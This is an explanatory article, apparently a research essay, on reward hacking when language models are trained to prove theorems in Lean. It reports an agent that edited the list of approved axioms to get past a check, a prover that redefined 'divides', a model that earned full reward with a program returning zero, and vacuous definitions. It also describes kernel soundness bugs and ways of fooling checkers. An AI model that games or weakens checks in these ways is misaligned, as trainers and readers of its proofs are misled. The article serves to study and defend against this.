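Neither study trained a theorem prover, and a model that writes only Lean has few opportunities to do anything worse than fake a proof. The LongCat team tested their finished model on general mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, which would not reveal this kind of change. The question matters more for general-purpose models that also prove theorems, like the Claude agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, because they use the same parameters for other tasks. The agent that edited the list of approved axioms shows that such models will sometimes weaken a check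 to get past it, but a single incident does not show that training on faulty rewards caused this behavior.

The Anthropic study also found that telling the model in the training prompt that exploiting the tests was acceptable reduced its wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though it still cheated in almost every attempt. The researchers' explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to see itself as misbehaving in general. If the same applies to provers, the usual combination of strict instructions and an exploitable check is a bad one. LongCat's prompts forbid the model to change the theorem or add axioms, so any reward for doing so would also reward disobedience.

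## Bugs in the proof checker and independent checking

In most of the cheating described so far, Lean's kernel correctly checked the file it received. Premise 1 is that it always does. In 2026, people working with AI models found several ways to make the kernel accept a proof of False, from which any statement follows. A prover that learned one of them could "prove" every lemma a trainer offered a reward for without altering a theorem or declaring an axiom, and the axiom listing would show nothing suspicious.

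### Where a checker can go wrong

Lean can accept a false theorem because of a flaw in its logic, a bug in the kernel, a bug in the software around the kernel, or hostile code that runs while Lean processes the file.

A flaw in the logic would be the worst of these, because even a perfect implementation of an inconsistent logic can prove False, but it is also the least likely. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates standard set theory into a type theory of the kind Lean uses, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in one would therefore produce a contradiction in the other, and mathematicians have relied on set theory for a century without finding one.

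With a kernel bug, the logic is fine but the program departs from it somewhere. The software around the kernel includes the elaborator, the compiler and the runtime, which manages memory. (The `apply?` bug was in this part.)

A Lean file can contain hostile code because Lean is also a programming language. Metaprograms in the file run while Lean processes it, and they can define new notation or tactics. They can also give the kernel a definition that no ordinary Lean text would produce, write to the disk, or change data in memory. Lean's manual recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

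### The bugs of 2026

In March, people using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq. In July, Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a hostile metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

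Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Nobody has proved or refuted it. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, a programming language. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later.

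*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains a bug in how Lean's kernel checked nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its members. It is nested when the type being defined appears inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of trees. The kernel handles such a definition by generating a simpler auxiliary type. If the definition had a parameter that none of the type's data used, the parameter vanished from the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it. A metaprogram could put a malformed expression there and then derive False. The same definition written as ordinary text would have caused an error, because Lean's elaborator does check that spot.

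Nanoda checked the spot too, but the older version accepted the malformed expression in Kumar's file because of an unrelated bug in how it handled expressions that extract one field from a structure. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and its fix came out a week before the Lean report. Kumar, who had produced the file with AI assistance, believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

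Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched Lean's kernel for more bugs with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (10 August 2026) lists 12 changes to the kernel, including the two July fixes. Five fix definite soundness bugs, one fixes a possible soundness bug, and most of the rest add extra checks.

More bugs followed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), dated 14 September, describes three new routes to False, all of which Selsam reported using OpenAI's internal models:

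- The kernel stored its answers about which expressions were equal in a way that made later answers depend on the order of the questions.
- When the kernel could not tell whether an expression was a proposition, it sometimes assumed that it was not, and skipped a safety check.
- The runtime counts references to each object in memory with a 32-bit counter. An attacker who forced the counter past its maximum could corrupt the memory that the kernel was using.

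All three need a deliberately constructed input.

A very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem also appeared in September. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that cuts a slice out of text. If the slice starts at an astronomically large position, Lean's logical definition of the function returns empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. A proof that used both versions could derive a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault because the proof relied on native evaluation, which appeared as an extra axiom in the axiom listing.

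Selsam found bugs by deliberately searching for them, and Trail of Bits, a security company, was testing a new method of AI code review. The published accounts of the other Lean bugs also credit people working with a model, and none describes a prover finding a kernel bug while training for reward. The evidence on premise 1 therefore differs from the evidence on premise 2, which models in training have repeatedly violated without being asked to.

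### Moving the check out of the prover's reach

One simple defence is to replay the proofs. When Lean builds a file, it saves the definitions, theorems and proof terms in a compiled file. A replay tool starts a fresh process, reads the compiled file and has the kernel check everything in it again. This exposes a metaprogram that slipped an unchecked theorem into Lean's records. But the tool relies on the compiled file being in the correct format, and a hostile program could have tampered with it. The original build has also already run whatever code the prover wrote.

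A program called comparator closes these gaps. The Lean developers built it for AI competitions with prizes, where entrants have a reason to cheat. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, it works as follows:

1. The organiser writes the target theorem in a trusted challenge file, with a placeholder for the proof. The prover submits a solution file that states the same theorem and proves it.
2. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which restricts where their code can write.
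3. It exports the results as plain data, which cannot run any code. It never loads the compiled files themselves.
4. It compares every definition that the theorem's statement depends on. A solution that redefined "divides", like the one LongCat's model wrote, would fail at this step.
5. It compares the axioms behind the proof with a list of permitted ones.
6. It replays the exported solution through Lean's kernel, and through nanoda as well if the organiser has enabled it.

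Comparator protects against hostile code much better than against bugs in the kernel. Of the five definite soundness bugs in the August list, three could not make it accept an invalid proof. The other two, including the one behind the Collatz file, could survive the export and make comparator accept an invalid proof if it used only Lean's own kernel.

After the Collatz case, some people suggested restricting metaprograms so that nobody could write such a file. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker can write a compiled file directly without going through the elaborator. The kernel has to reject a bad term wherever it comes from.

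### A second kernel

If one attempt in 1,000 exploits a flaw in Lean's kernel, one in 1,000 exploits a flaw in nanoda, and the two are independent, then one attempt in a million would get past both. These rates are made up and far too high, but they show why a second kernel can be valuable even if it has as many bugs as the first.

The record since July gives some idea of how often the two kernels fail together:

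| Fault in Lean's kernel or runtime | What nanoda did |
|---|---|
| Nested types (July) | The old version accepted the Collatz file because of its own bug, since fixed |
| Mistakes from OpenAI's first search (August) | Caught all of them |
| Answers that depended on order (September) | Caught both known exploits |
| Skipped check on propositions (September) | Accepted the false proof |
| Overflowing counter (September) | Unaffected, since it does not use Lean's runtime |

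Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, is unimpressed by independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, published on 30 July, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no instance of such a checker detecting an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. Nanoda, after all, had accepted the Collatz file too. Most of the entries in the table came later. They aren't quite the instances Paulson was asking for, because Selsam found the bugs by looking for them, not because nanoda rejected somebody's proof. But they do show that nanoda would have stopped most of these exploits, which is enough for a trainer.

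Separate kernels are not always independent. Lean4Lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the same bug with nested types as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was ported directly from that kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* describes another checker that began as a copy of nanoda, so it may have inherited some of nanoda's mistakes. Even kernels with no code in common can have bugs in the same place if the rules there are hard to implement correctly.

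### Optimising against both

The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that false proofs arrive at random, but training makes them less random. At that rate, in rounds of 8,192 attempts, the size that Ren and colleagues used, the model would get a false proof past both kernels about once in 122 rounds. GRPO would then give that proof a large advantage, as it does any lone success in a group, and the model would become more likely to write similar ones. The second kernel delays the exploit, but once training has reinforced it, the one-in-a-million rate no longer applies.

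The delay could also be much shorter. Suppose the trainer uses only Lean's kernel at first and adds nanoda later. The model can learn to exploit Lean's kernel after about 1,000 attempts, and then needs only about 1,000 more to find a version that also fools nanoda. Lemmas help an honest prover for the same reason. To prevent this, a trainer should run both kernels from the start and give no reward to a proof that only one of them accepts.

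Disagreements between the kernels should then give a trainer who records them plenty of warning. At the rates above, about 2,000 false proofs would fool exactly one kernel for every one that fooled both. Some disagreements are harmless, because a kernel can also reject a valid proof. Sonanoda, for example, rejected all 49 invalid tests in the Arena but accepted only 100 of the 102 valid ones.

Kumar's file shows how a single proof can exploit two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel did not check one part of the definition, so that part could hold any malformed expression that nanoda accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the nature of the kernel bug made it possible to exploit unrelated bugs in an external checker at the same time.

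Models can also learn about old bugs from their training data, which may include the fixes and tests that Lean's developers publish. A trainer who keeps using an old version of Lean is therefore relying on a checker with publicly documented bugs.

### Kernels that come with a proof

A kernel is a program, so people can try to prove it correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reported a proof for parts of Lean's kernel, and the work had already exposed one soundness bug. By August 2026 the consistency proof still did not cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura says that trying to finish this part would have exposed the bug.

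Another verified kernel, con-leche, was finished first. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (October 2026), de Moura says that Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm can't accept a proof of False. Con-leche is also fast, and checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds.

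The compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program could still have bugs. To guard against these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's and Rust's compilers are unlikely to share a bug, so a proof that passes both kernels is very unlikely to have passed because of a compiler bug. The approach is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche.

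Since version 4.35.0, a single Lean command can recheck a project with the official kernel and four others: nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron. De Moura says the current approach does not scale to the largest projects, some of which have tens of millions of lines. Adding more kernels also cannot detect a badly worded theorem. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) got a misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture to pass six kernel checks.

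Paulson would prefer a smaller kernel, with less to verify. Lean's kernel has inductive types built in, while Isabelle and its relatives HOL Light and HOL4 construct them outside the kernel from a few simple principles, so a mistake in the construction can't introduce a contradiction. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. For a trainer, switching would mean giving up mathlib and the provers already trained on Lean. A new Lean tool, lean-inductive-models, partly follows Paulson's approach by translating inductive types into simpler forms that are easier to check. It caught both of the September exploits that depended on the order of the kernel's checks.

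### A bet about the next false proof

In September 2026 two people who work on formal verification, Max and Thomas, made a public bet of $256 on whether an AI-generated false proof will fool experts within a year. For Max to win, somebody must publish a Lean proof that passes comparator and attracts discussion, for example because it claims to settle an important problem. At least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time on it, and the flaw must go undiscovered for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the theorem's statement. The loser pays a charity chosen by the winner.

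Max, who has a background in cybersecurity, expects companies to train heavily on theorem proving because proofs are easy to check. He expects the resulting models to cheat, as models trained by reinforcement learning usually have. Max thinks this may already have happened with Lean, since it is unclear whether every bug OpenAI reported came from a deliberate search. Reviewers could easily recognise the Collatz file as a cheat, but Max thinks a more capable model could hide its exploit better.

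Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for Lean's mathematical library, agrees that there are more bugs to find and that some model will exploit them, but argues that people would probably notice because exploits are usually brittle. A bad definition that the kernel wrongly accepts may still cause an error when someone prints it out and enters it as ordinary text, as the Collatz one did. Metaprograms that interfere with Lean also have to use a few distinctive commands, which reviewers can search for. Comparator exports a proof as plain data, so experts can inspect it however they like without running the prover's code. Thomas does worry that a small exploit could go unnoticed in 100 million lines.

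The terms help Max by including misstated theorems, which Thomas admits he considered only lightly, but they also help Thomas by requiring the proof to survive two days of expert attention. Most AI-generated proofs get much less. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that nobody had yet systematically run the tests needed before trusting the Lean code that came with many of OpenAI's October results.

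### What paying for lemmas adds

Thomas's defences work when experts have a reason to be suspicious, as they would with a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. A lemma in a training log gives them no such reason, and the reward has already changed the model by the time anyone reads the lemma, if anyone does.

Rewarding individual lemmas also gives the model more chances to find a bug. Suppose each rewarded check carries a one in ten million chance that the model happens to find a kernel exploit. Over 100 rounds of 8,192 whole proofs, the chance of at least one exploit is about 8%. If the trainer instead checks ten lemmas in each attempt and rewards each separately, it is about 56%. The real chance per check is unknown and may be tiny, since most of the 2026 kernel bugs could not be triggered from ordinary Lean text. But as long as it is small, ten times as many checks mean roughly ten times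 the risk.

Running more checks also gives the trainer a reason to make each one faster. Axiom Math's *verify proof* describes a proof-checking service that trusts the Lean environment to behave correctly so that it can handle large numbers of proofs, and recommends slower, isolated checkers for untrusted code. A trainer can save time by running the quick check first and using comparator and a second kernel only on the lemmas that pass, because a rejected lemma earns no credit anyway.

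Comparator needs a trusted statement, but here the model has written the lemma. If the trainer copies the lemma together with the model's notation and definitions, the challenge file is no longer trustworthy. One solution is to accept only lemmas whose statements compile in a fresh file that imports only mathlib, and to reject any submission that contains a metaprogram. De Moura's objection does not apply here, because a prover that can submit only text cannot write a compiled file. Banning metaprograms would block the known routes to most of the kernel bugs, but not something like `apply?`, which is an ordinary tactic.

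A trainer can also test for exploits directly. AlphaProof already tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, and if Lean ever accepted both a proof and a disproof of the same statement, the checker or the file would have to be faulty. Another test is to mix a few false lemmas, such as 2 = 5, into the training problems. These have no valid proof, so a single pass would be reason enough to stop the run and inspect the proof.

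## Formal statements that do not say what was meant

A prover can earn reward for a theorem that nobody wanted if whoever translated the mathematics into Lean made a mistake. This can happen even with several kernels, a trusted challenge file and no extra axioms. Such a mistake breaks premise 5, that the formal statements mean what their writers intended.

### Where translations go wrong

Some mistakes come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic:

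```lean
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := by norm_num
example : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by norm_num
example : (1 : ℕ) / 2 = 0 := by norm_num
```

A Lean function has to return a value of the right type for every input. Subtraction of natural numbers therefore stops at 0, division by zero gives 0, and division of natural numbers drops the remainder. These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent, because the library's theorems about division require a nonzero divisor wherever it matters. But someone who copies a formula from a textbook may not notice that it means something different in Lean.

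The next table gives an example of each common mistake. The polynomials come from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's collection of problem statements. The other examples come from the benchmark audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues.

| Mistake | Original mathematics | Lean version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing hypothesis | 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints | Allows the points to coincide | False |
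| Dropped part | Prove an inequality and find when equality holds | Only the inequality | Too weak |
| Wrong domain | A property of positive whole numbers | Includes 0 | Vacuous |
| Wrong definition | Polynomials whose coefficients are all odd | Includes the zero coefficients above the degree | No polynomial qualifies |
| Contradictory hypotheses | N is the smallest period of a repeating word | No number below N is a period, not even 0 | Vacuous |
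| Lean's arithmetic | 5 is the smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9 | Drops remainders, so 1/2 and 5/9 are both 0 | False |

The wrong domain is a good example of how much a small slip can matter. The original theorem concerns a sequence of whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. If the terms a_d, added over all divisors d of n, come to 2ⁿ for every positive n, then n always divides a_n. Here is the Lean version, with a proof added:

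```lean
theorem wrong_domain (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n :=
  absurd (ha 0) (by simp)
```

The hypothesis `ha` now also covers n = 0. In Lean the set of divisors of 0 is empty, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies 0 = 1, and the conclusion follows without any argument about divisibility.

Other contradictions are harder to spot. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a Lean statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. The statement had passed a check of its meaning, but a review of the proof found that two of its hypotheses, one about the completeness of the list of zeros and one about their order, could not both hold.

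The informal text can also be at fault. *Formal Conjectures* classifies 291 mistakes that contributors have corrected in the collection. In 252 of them, the informal text was clear and the formal translation was wrong. In the other 39, the informal text left out something experts were expected to know or contained an error.

### Too weak or impossible to prove

A mistake in a formal statement can make it easier to prove or make it false, and the two affect a prover differently. Leaving out part of the conclusion makes the statement weaker and so easier to prove, while leaving out a hypothesis makes it stronger, and often false, because the theorem then has to hold in more cases. Ammanamanchi and colleagues group both under "specification errors" and say that these typically make a problem easier, but that is true only of the first kind.

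Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main example of a missing hypothesis is harmless. A textbook exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V asks for a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T and whose image under T is the whole range of T. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which they say the theorem needs. But the Lean statement is more general than the exercise and still true, because the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, guarantees such a subspace in every vector space.

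A wrong definition can make a formal statement vacuous or false, depending on where it appears. For example, if no polynomial satisfies a faulty definition of "odd coefficients", a statement about every polynomial with odd coefficients is vacuous, and a statement that such a polynomial exists is false.

A false statement wastes training attempts. Every attempt fails, so GRPO makes no update, and the statement looks like a hard problem. A weak statement does more damage because the model can prove it, and the update then reinforces whatever the model wrote.

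### What the benchmark audit counted

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. Of these, 398 came with a machine-checked certificate, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a proof that its hypotheses contradict each other. But 199 of the 398 are the ProverBench axioms mentioned earlier, which are not mistranslations. Without them, ProverBench has nine certified warnings among 325 problems.

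The share of faulty problems can't be calculated by dividing the number of warnings by the roughly 10,300 problems, which would give nearly half. Seven of the 13 versions are copies or revisions of miniF2F, so the same flaw can appear several times. Two of them contain identical statements and contribute 74 warnings each. One statement can also trigger several warnings, and many warnings are harmless. A typical one means only that the program could not prove that a divisor is nonzero. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues reviewed 55 warnings of this general kind by hand, 13 were false alarms. The count also misses mistakes, because a program that checks only the Lean file can't detect that half the original problem is missing.

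They also tested how much such faults affect scores by hand-correcting 20 problems with provably broken statements. The small DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model and an 8-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover solved none of the original versions, which had no proofs, so corrections could only raise their scores. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved three of the corrected versions and Kimina-Prover solved two. By contrast, the provers they tested scored lower on a later version of ProofNet that strengthens statements that were too weak. The two kinds of error can partly cancel in a benchmark's total, so a plausible score is no evidence that the statements are right.

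Better estimates of the error rate come from studies that compared each statement with its source:

- *Formal Conjectures* reports a review of 100 statements that found 14 unfaithful, which it treats as a minimum. Seven of the 14 were still at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak.
- *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems from a leading journal. After people had translated and reviewed all of them, AI models found mistakes in 11. In seven other cases the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false without it.
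- *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports a pilot study in which 19% of a model's translations of graduate-level analysis had changed the meaning.

The samples are small and cover different mathematics, but all three rates are between 14% and 22%. If lemmas are mistranslated at a similar rate, a trainer who rewards thousands of them will reward many that do not say what was meant.

### Erdős Problem 124

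The best-known case of an AI proving an easier problem than people expected is Erdős Problem 124. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to prove the Lean version of the problem in Google DeepMind's collection.

The problem concerns whole numbers d₁ < d₂ < … < d_r, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(dᵢ − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is to determine whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7, and whether the same holds for every other set that qualifies.

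The easier version includes d⁰ = 1 among the powers. The harder version allows only powers with exponent at least k, for some k ≥ 1, and requires that the bases have no common factor.

The easier version has a short proof. If all the powers of all the bases are listed in increasing order and N is the next one, then for each base d the powers already listed add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1), by the geometric series formula. Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, all the powers listed so far add up to at least N − 1. Each new power is therefore at most one more than the sum of everything before it, so the sums leave no gaps and every positive whole number is such a sum. In the harder version the small powers are missing, so the sum can fall short of N − 1 and this argument fails.

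Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the Lean statement a misformalization, citing Alexeev's December 2025 account on the Xena blog, and say that Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended. But Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, wrote in a thread on the Lean community's forum (Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, 2025) that the Lean statement correctly translates a question Erdős asked in two problem collections in 1997. The harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have meant to ask the harder version in 1997 and miswrote it, but nobody can check this.

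*Formal Conjectures* adds that the original Lean statement mistakenly included an extra hypothesis, but that Aristotle's proof did not use it. So Bloom's description seems more accurate. The Lean proof answers a question that Erdős asked, but people mistook it for a harder one. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* page now lists the two versions as separate theorems and credits Aristotle only with the easier one.

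Bloom's explanation appeared about three hours after the forum thread began, much faster scrutiny than a lemma in a training log would get.

### Full reward for returning zero

Tan found that a model can learn to exploit weak statements without altering them. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fill in missing programs in Dafny, a programming language in which each program comes with a formal specification and a verifier checks that the program meets it. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the verifier, 0.1 if it compiled but failed the verifier, and 0 otherwise. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

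Tan then read the model's answers to five of these problems. One was about packing cowbells, and its specification required only that the answer not be negative. The model earned full reward with a program that always returns zero. In simplified form, with different names, it looks like this:

```dafny
method pack(cowbells: seq<int>) returns (answer: int)
  ensures answer >= 0
{
  answer := 0;
}
```

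Another problem was to calculate the remaining area of a farm. Its specification defined a helper function that calculates this area and required the program's output to equal the helper function's output. The model's program only called the helper function.

Tan calls both cases specification hacking, but they violate different premises. The cowbell case violates premise 5 because its specification does not express the problem. The farm case violates premise 4. Its specification does express the problem, and the model's program is correct, but the model earned full credit for copying an answer that was already in the file.

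A check in Tan's reward gave no credit to a program that had changed the specification, but it could not detect a specification that was poor from the start. Five problems are also too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from such shortcuts.

Tan then had a language model rate each task in a larger benchmark, and kept those that had faithful specifications, were not too easy, and did not give away too much. Of the 677 tasks from the source used in the first experiment, 196 remained. On the filtered benchmark, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Harder problems and a new answer format must account for some of the difference from the first run, so that difference does not measure the amount of hacking.

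### Why lemmas need more care than finished proofs

A misstated lemma does not make a finished proof wrong, because the kernel has checked that the target follows from the lemmas as written, whatever their author meant. To trust the result, a reader only has to check the meaning of the target and the definitions it uses. For Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, this means checking one short statement about whole numbers instead of roughly 30,000 theorems.

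Finishing a proof also exposes bad lemmas. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes agents that formalized research papers from a plan of intermediate statements. One statement was an estimate whose right-hand side could shrink to zero while its left-hand side stayed positive, so it implied 1 ≤ 0. The agents repaired it before completing the proof. A lemma that was too weak would also have caused a problem at the step that relied on it.

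A trainer who pays for a lemma as soon as Lean accepts its proof has no such test. Suppose the target is that a continuous function f that is positive on K, a closed and bounded set of real numbers with at least one member, is never smaller there than some fixed number c > 0. The natural plan is to show that f has a smallest value on K, and use that value as c. The next example, adapted from one in *The Faithfulness Gap*, translates this step in two ways:

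```lean
-- intended: one x works for every y
lemma has_min (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hK : IsCompact K)
    (hne : K.Nonempty) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f x ≤ f y := by sorry

-- mistranslated: each y may have its own x
lemma has_min' (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hK : IsCompact K)
    (hne : K.Nonempty) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f x ≤ f y :=
  fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl _⟩
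```

The second version swaps the order of "there is an x" and "for every y". Its proof takes one line, because for each y we can choose x = y. The lemma uses the right set and function, has a fitting name, and Lean accepts it without `sorry` or extra axioms, so it earns full credit.

It cannot support the target, however. Its proof never uses the assumptions about K, and the same argument works for f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where f is positive but comes as close to 0 as one likes. If the trainer required Lean to derive the target from the lemma, the missing step would show up at once. (In practice mathlib already contains the intended lemma, so a good prover would just cite it. A new lemma about an open problem would have no such substitute.)

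Giving credit only for lemmas that are proved in Lean raises the share that are misstated. Suppose a model translates 100 steps of informal proofs into lemmas, of which 90 are faithful, five are too weak and five are false. If the prover proves 18 of the faithful lemmas, all of the weak ones and none of the false ones, 23 lemmas earn credit and 22% of them are misstated, compared with 10% of the original 100. On harder mathematics, where the prover might prove only five of the faithful lemmas but still all of the weak ones, half of the credit would go to misstated lemmas. If the model that earns the credit also writes the translations, training would favour whatever habits produced the weak ones.

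A translator can also correct mistakes in the original. *LeanSide* (2026) translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged its translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones, a rate about ten times as high. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes did not match. The faulty step did not compile in Lean, so the system revised the translation until it did, which corrected the mistake. A trainer who used such translations to score informal reasoning would sometimes reward a wrong step because the translator had fixed it.

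How much this problem matters depends on what the trainer rewards. If a model writes its lemmas directly in Lean, with no informal version, they have no earlier meaning to misrepresent, and the only question is whether they help (premise 3). ProD-RL is close to this case, since it gives a plan no credit if its lemmas are too weak to imply the target. The risk is greatest when lemmas stand in for informal steps. *ProofFlow* (2025), for instance, turns each step of a written proof into its own Lean lemma and records which earlier lemmas it depends on. If a trainer rewarded each of these lemmas separately, the rewards would be correct only if each lemma matched its step.

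### Definitions that a model writes

A wrong lemma earns credit once, but a wrong definition can corrupt every lemma that mentions it. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of graduate algebra problems in Lean, lists ways in which models' translations compile but say nothing. In the simplest, the theorem's conclusion is just `True`, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote 85 times. A less visible kind puts `True` into a definition:

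```lean
def IsSpecial (n : ℕ) : Prop := True

lemma two_special : IsSpecial 2 := trivial
lemma sum_special (m n : ℕ) (hm : IsSpecial m)
    (hn : IsSpecial n) : IsSpecial (m + n) := trivial
```

The two lemmas look like ordinary mathematics, so someone who read only their statements would have no reason to doubt them. A model could prove many more in the same way.

The LongCat prover cheated during training by redefining "divides". The models in *Lean-GAP* wrote empty definitions even though they were only translating and were not rewarded for easy proofs. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) reports that in early experiments, even strong agents often produced one unfaithful definition, buried in the file, that undermined the meaning of every theorem they were supposed to formalize.

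A less extreme mistake can be harder to diagnose. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes agents that translated a logic textbook. While translating a long definition of a proof system's rules, an agent left out the final condition on variables, roughly that a conclusion about all x must come from an argument about an arbitrary x. Later, an agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem about the system and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. In other cases, agents that inherited a false statement built workarounds instead of fixing it. Another definition was too loose, which made later lemmas trivial to prove.

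A faulty definition makes the training signal misleading, because good attempts fail on lemmas that the definition has made false and poor attempts succeed on lemmas that it has made trivial.

The rule suggested earlier, to accept only lemmas that compile in a fresh file importing nothing but mathlib, would prevent this because the model could not use its own definitions. It would also rule out much research mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* includes 251 files of definitions and basic results that mathlib lacks, mostly to state its problems. A prover may have to invent further definitions to solve such a problem, as Kummer did with regular primes, and no trusted version of those new definitions would exist.

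## How a formal statement can be checked against its meaning

Lean can prove two statements equivalent only if both are written in Lean. An English sentence has no formal meaning until somebody translates it, and the translation is what is in doubt, so no program can settle whether a Lean statement is faithful to the English. A check can look for signs of a mistake, or it can compare the statement with something people already trust, such as a second formal version or an expert's reading, though the comparison is only as reliable as that reference.

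Sometimes the English text leaves out a detail needed to judge whether a formal translation is faithful. For example, a textbook may use "natural number" without specifying whether 0 is included. The labelling instructions in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) include a separate label, "not decidable", for translations of this kind.

### Traps, counterexamples and contradictions

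The cheapest checks need only the Lean file. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for risky operations and then try to prove them harmless. Take this claim:

```lean
theorem down_and_up (n : ℕ) : n - 1 + 1 = n := by sorry
```

Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so the program tries to prove that n is at least 1. Nothing in the statement guarantees this, so the program issues a warning, and the claim is false for n = 0. With the extra hypothesis 0 < n, the tactic `omega` would prove the condition and the program would not issue a warning. Other programs in the set check for division by a value that might be zero, logarithms and square roots outside their usual domain, and variables that a statement introduces but never uses.

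A language model can remove some of the harmless warnings by reading the surrounding code. On ProverBench, this cut the number of warnings from 427 to 277 without losing any confirmed mistake. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend switching off a Lean feature that automatically adds undeclared variables, because it can turn a misspelt name into a new variable and the file will still compile.

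Searches for counterexamples and for contradictory hypotheses give stronger evidence, because Lean can confirm what they find. Neither search can detect a lemma that is true but too weak, and those are the lemmas that earn a prover credit.

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that of 314 statements with Lean proofs, 73.6% were true and not trivial, but only about 43% were faithful to the problem. The 43% is a rough estimate from one person's review of 45 examples. For a problem whose answer was 129, one weak statement was only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129.

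### Tests that a statement should pass

Programmers test a program on inputs for which they know the right answer. People can test a definition in the same way:

```lean
def MyPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ d, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n

example : MyPrime 7 := by sorry      -- true
example : ¬ MyPrime 9 := by sorry    -- true
example : ¬ MyPrime 1 := by sorry    -- false
```

The definition is supposed to describe prime numbers. It accepts 7 and rejects 9, but it also accepts 1, so nobody can prove the last line. A definition that holds for every number, like `IsSpecial` in the previous section, would fail any test that required it to reject something. But tests find only the mistakes that somebody thought of, and the prime definition would have looked correct without the third test.

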